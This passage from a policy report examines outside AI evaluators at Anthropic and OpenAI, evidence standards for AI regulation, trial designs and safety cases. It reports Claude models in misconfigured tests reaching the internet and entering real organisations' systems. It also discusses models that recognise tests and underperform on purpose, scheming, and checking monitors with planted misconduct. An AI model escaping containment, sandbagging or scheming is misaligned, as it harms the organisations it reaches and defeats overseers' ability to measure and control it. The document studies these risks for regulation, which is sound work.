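Outside testing can also create risks. Tom's Guide reports that cybersecurity tests involving outside contractors in 2026 were supposed to be sealed off, but they were misconfigured, and Claude models reached the open internet and got into the systems of real organisations. Evaluators of powerful models need to be good at containing them as well as measuring them, and adding evaluators creates more places where something can go wrong.

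### What came of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, give them access similar to an employee's, and let them publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depended on their findings. On its face, Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, announced the same day, does not meet the condition about other business.

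On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the quoted phrase does not specify who chooses the auditor or what the auditor may see or publish.

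People who spoke to Reuters said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic then moved closer to its pledge. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary widely.

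| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
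| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with limited access | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators. The company is developing three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after SecureBio reviews the August report.

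OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce, the evaluator, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

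Rules about talking to employees may matter more than access to models, because employees can tell evaluators what to look for. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. When employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale.

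OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But staff may be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, including OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

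OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI appear to have no comparable public programme. METR's published findings on Anthropic came from work begun before the September pledge, and Transluce was not due to start its six weeks at OpenAI until early December.

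## Should rules prescribe study designs, quality criteria or neither?

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims, but lawmakers still have to decide what evidence the developer must produce. Disagreement over this requirement comes partly from a broader dispute about how much evidence lawmakers need before they regulate AI at all.

### How much evidence should a costly rule need?

In 2024, 17 academics published a call for evidence-based AI policy, hosted by Stanford University. They argued that "highly committal" rules should require a high standard of evidence for the risks, because a law based on a poor understanding of a risk could do more harm than good. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

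*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that such a standard would lead lawmakers to neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also know more about harms that are easy to measure. And a good safety record can hide a serious danger. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every launch would complete nine missions in a row 39% of the time.

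They also worry about delay, because tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research to put off regulation. They add that five of the 17 academics had company ties that the call did not disclose. A note from October 2024 acknowledges unlisted affiliations without naming them. A later article in *Science* by many of the same academics lists such ties. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read the call more critically, but they don't make its argument wrong.

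Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost companies much less.

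One proposal sets out 15 goals for rules on AI developers. For example, developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, commission an independent assessment, monitor how people use the models and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Compulsory records matter because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to write down the dangers its staff notice.

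By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals as of February 2025, and the US had fully adopted one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments. Illinois has since come closer with its annual compliance audits.

### Where the two sides still disagree

The *Science* article, published in July 2025 by 20 scholars, is closer to this position than the 2024 call was. Rishi Bommasani, the article's lead author, says in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that lawmakers are not "paralyzed" by the lack of it. The scholars want companies to disclose more and let outsiders test models before release. They also want testers to publish how much time and access they had, and the law to protect researchers who test models in good faith.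 They acknowledge that opponents of regulation have used demands for evidence to block it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm, so policymakers can base rules on evidence without waiting for people to get hurt.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should happen when good evidence doesn't exist. If a trial is missing, the developer can release the model when regulators have to prove it is dangerous, but not when the developer has to prove it is safe. A high standard of proof would also affect some risks more than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled studies and theory. Lawmakers who applied one high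 standard to both would act on deepfakes first, even if the other risks were worse.

Neither side asks for a particular study design, but both positions affect the choice of design. Bommasani and his co-authors want policy to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Measuring it requires comparing the model with those tools, so a regulator who demanded proof of marginal risk would in practice favour uplift studies over benchmarks.

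A requirement to run a randomised trial doesn't fit neatly into Casper and colleagues' categories. It is a process rule, because it governs how developers assess their models. But if the trial takes eight months, the requirement has the effect of an eight-month ban on release. Their argument that process rules impose little burden is convincing for registration and reporting, but much less so for trials.

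### Should officials rank study designs?

Officials who don't require trials could still decide to trust them more than other evidence. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that trials deserve no special status, because the best method depends on what researchers want to find out and what they already know.

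Part of their case is that an unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. A trial's estimate is unbiased if it would be right on average over many repetitions, but researchers usually run the trial once. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on RCTs*, compare this to an archer who is unbiased but never hits the target, because half the shots land two feet to the left and half land two feet to the right.

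They also point out that every method depends on assumptions. Anyone who ranks trials first is assuming that researchers meet the assumptions behind trials more often than those behind other methods. Assigning people at random is easier than keeping the groups comparable afterwards. The groups can come to differ if more people drop out of one of them, or if participants know which group they are in, as they do in any uplift trial of a chatbot. *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met* (Cook, 2018) lists the conditions for calling a single randomised experiment a gold standard.

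Some commentators replied that other methods have all the same problems and more of their own. That reply is strong when the alternative is to compare people who chose to use a model with people who didn't, but weaker when the alternative doesn't compare groups. For example, an engineer who traces exactly how a model got out of its sandbox can learn the cause of the escape without a control group.

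Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, defends randomisation on different grounds, arguing that a trial does not need perfectly balanced groups because its margin of error already allows for imbalance. Senn recommends that researchers balance the factors they know about and randomise the rest. This answers the complaint about the archer, since a proper analysis of a trial also includes an estimate of how far off the result is likely to be. Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, adds that the shift towards experiments and other careful ways of identifying causes greatly improved the credibility of research in economics.

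Senn also disputes a simulation result that matters for uplift trials. Deaton and Cartwright reported that a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% could have a true rate of 13.5% when a treatment affects a few people much more than others. Senn ran his own simulation and got an average false-positive rate of 4%. He suspects the results differ because he tested the claim that the treatment has no effect on the people in the trial, while Deaton and Cartwright tested the claim that it has no average effect in the population those people came from. For misuse, the people outside the trial matter most, so Deaton and Cartwright's version seems closer to what a regulator needs to know.

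The two sides disagree less about applying a trial's result elsewhere. Senn likes that half of their paper much more, and says that randomisation strengthens the weakest link in an argument without making the whole argument equally strong. The computer scientist Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, also rejects the supremacy of trials. But he thinks that advice to combine many kinds of evidence is too vague without a formal method, and he recommends one based on diagrams of cause and effect. In a simple case, it leads to this formula:

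effect among attackers = sum over types of people of (effect on that type in the trial × that type's share of attackers)

Suppose a model raises success by 2 percentage points for novices and by 20 points for people with laboratory experience. In a trial with 80% novices, the average effect is 5.6 points. If 30% of real attackers are novices, the average effect among them all is 14.6 points.

The calculation assumes that an inexperienced attacker gets as much help as an inexperienced student. Deaton and Cartwright accept that Pearl's method shows which assumptions a prediction needs, but point out that somebody still has to justify them. For AI misuse, justifying the assumptions is harder than identifying them, because nobody has a representative sample of attackers.

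Deaton and Cartwright have the better argument against a general ranking, but they concede that trials are good at persuading distrustful audiences because trials need little prior knowledge. A regulator should be distrustful when reading a developer's evidence about its own model. This is a good reason to prefer a well-run trial to a weaker comparison when both address the same question about cause and effect, but not to prefer a trial to a red-teamer's working attack.

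### Safety cases

Instead of prescribing tests, officials could ask the developer to make a complete argument for safety, known as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Industries from carmaking to healthcare already use safety cases and are supposed to update them throughout a system's life.

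*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome (that the system is safe enough), so a developer cannot meet it just by showing that it followed a standard or used state-of-the-art tests. The developer has to explain why the results, taken together, justify the release.

For example, a developer might argue that a model won't significantly increase the risk of biological attacks during its first six months on the company's own servers. It could give two reasons: the model adds little to what novices can do, and novices can't get past its safeguards. If each reason independently has a 90% chance of being sound, an argument that needs only one of them has a 99% chance of holding, while an argument that needs both has an 81% chance. A list of test results wouldn't show which argument the developer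 is making.

Independence is often the weak point. If the model recognises tests and hides what it can do, both reasons could fail together.

The developer also writes the case, and so chooses how to present the evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own aims. The reviewers found important gaps when they applied the rigour they thought the release decision required. They blame the state of the field more than the company, and think outside review can help counter confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. They also worry that public criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. A legal duty to share them, at least with a regulator, would reduce that risk.

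### Trials twice a year

The twice-yearly trials that METR suggests would check whether the benchmarks developers run on every model were still reliable. Developers would prepare safeguards in advance, because they can take months to build and test.

METR adds the condition that developers must be able to reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on downloaded copies. The proposal also fails if the danger between trials is too great to accept.

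A simple calculation shows how much reversibility matters. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the expected harm per month from releasing a dangerous model, and *D* the monthly cost of delay, including the benefits that users miss. If the developer can fix the problem as soon as the trial finds it, waiting prevents only the harm that would happen before the result. Waiting is then worthwhile if

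*p* × *H* > *D*

If *p* is 5%, *H* has to be more than 20 times *D*.

Now suppose people can keep copies of the model. The trial result is eight months away, attackers could use the model for 36 months, and the trial has a 95% chance of detecting the danger. Waiting prevents the first eight months of harm and, 95% of the time, the other 28 as well. On average, that is 34.6 months of harm avoided for eight months of delay, so waiting is worthwhile if

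*p* × *H* × 34.6 > *D* × 8

*H* now has to be only about 4.6 times *D*. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that suits a model on a company's servers could be much too lenient for one that anyone can download. The average also hides the possibility of a single catastrophe in the first month, which no later change to the safeguards could undo.

METR also suggests that researchers could recruit participants continuously and test new models as they come out, if people need constant evidence. This would shorten the wait but leave fewer people to test each model. If the Active Site trial had split its 77 participants with AI access equally among the four frontier models released while it ran, each model would have had about 19 people.

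### Three draft clauses and one model

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and the next shared trial is due to start in July. The model scores below the danger thresholds on tests of hazardous knowledge and refuses nearly all harmful requests, so it passes every benchmark. Lawmakers are considering three clauses, and each would lead to a different decision.

Under the clause "a randomised trial is required", the developer can't release the model on benchmark results alone. But the clause doesn't specify the trial's size or task, so the developer needn't wait until July. It could recruit 20 students, run a short trial in January and release the model in February. With ten people per group and a task as hard as Active Site's, the trial would almost always fail to detect a doubling of the success rate.

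Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a laboratory trial with 440 people per group, which might cost up to $11 million. The release would then have to wait until at least September. At the pace of summer 2025, about 13 frontier models would come out in the first six months of that wait, and testing each one would require a separate group of participants. Even then, the trial would provide little evidence about deception by the model or untested routes to a weapon.

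The clause "a standard test battery is required" allows the developer to release the model immediately. It costs little, applies equally to every company and gives officials a result they can check. It does not address risks outside the battery or a model that recognises the questions. A developer would still comply if its own red-teamers found a new danger the day before release.

The clean result might be a warning sign, because OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most virology experts by early 2025. A low score from a leading model in late 2026 could mean that testers had failed to draw out its full ability or that it had deliberately underperformed. If the model scored as highly as its predecessors, it would fail the battery, as would most of its competitors. Officials would then have to block all of these models or raise the threshold, and they would need something like a randomised trial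 to know how high to set it.

Under the clause "evidence must meet stated validity criteria", the decision depends on what the developer claims. It can't release the model in January on the claim that the model wouldn't help novices in a laboratory, because its benchmarks don't measure that and the last trial tested older models. But it could claim that its safeguards will keep novices from getting such help until the trial is over. Skilled outsiders could test this within weeks by attacking the safeguards. If the attacks failed, the developer could release the model with the safeguards on and commit to what it would do if the trial found a large effect.

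A developer planning to let anyone download the model couldn't make this second claim, because users could remove the safeguards. Lawmakers therefore wouldn't have to write METR's distinction between reversible and irreversible releases into the clause, because it would follow from the criteria.

This clause has weaknesses too. A developer may leave out a risk unless the rule lists the risks it must address. Officials with little expertise could accept a well-written but weak argument, or treat good records as proof of a good study, as regulators did with bisphenol A. Smaller companies wouldn't know in advance what evidence would be enough. Officials could publish examples of acceptable evidence, but cautious companies would copy them, and the examples could gradually become a design mandate.

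For this model, the third clause leads to the most sensible decision if lawmakers add a default for claims that nobody can yet support. Without one, a developer could argue that missing evidence allows it to go ahead, while a regulator could argue the opposite. A reasonable default would be to keep the model on the company's servers with strong safeguards until the trial results are available. If that still left too much risk, the developer would have to wait. Officials could still require every developer to run, at a minimum, a short set of standard tests so that they could compare models.

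### Which designs can support which claims?

To apply validity criteria, officials need to know which designs can support the claim a developer is making.

| Safety claim | Design that can support it | What the evidence needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a particular kind of dangerous knowledge | Benchmark | Expert scores on the same questions and format, and strong elicitation |
| The new model is no more capable than an older one in a particular area | The same benchmark run on both | Identical questions and scoring, and strong elicitation of both models |
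| The model raises novices' success by no more than a stated amount | Randomised uplift trial | A realistic task, a limit set in advance, and enough people to rule out a larger effect |
| Attackers with stated skills and resources can't get past the safeguards | Red-teaming | Testers with at least those skills and resources; one success disproves the claim |
| The model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests | Large random sample of realistic requests | About 3,000 independent requests with no harmful answers |
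| A particular instruction or tool doesn't make the model misbehave more | Randomised runs with and without it | Enough runs, and evidence that the model doesn't recognise the test |
| Staff would notice if the model misbehaved | Planted misconduct and attacks on the monitoring system | Cases that the staff don't know about in advance |
| The model isn't causing a common harm in real use | Observation after release | A comparison group or a reliable earlier baseline |
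| Testers haven't overlooked a serious risk | No design can establish this; open-ended testing gives partial support | Varied testers, enough time and broad access |
| The release as a whole is safe enough | Safety case that combines several designs | Outside review, and stated conditions under which the argument stops applying |
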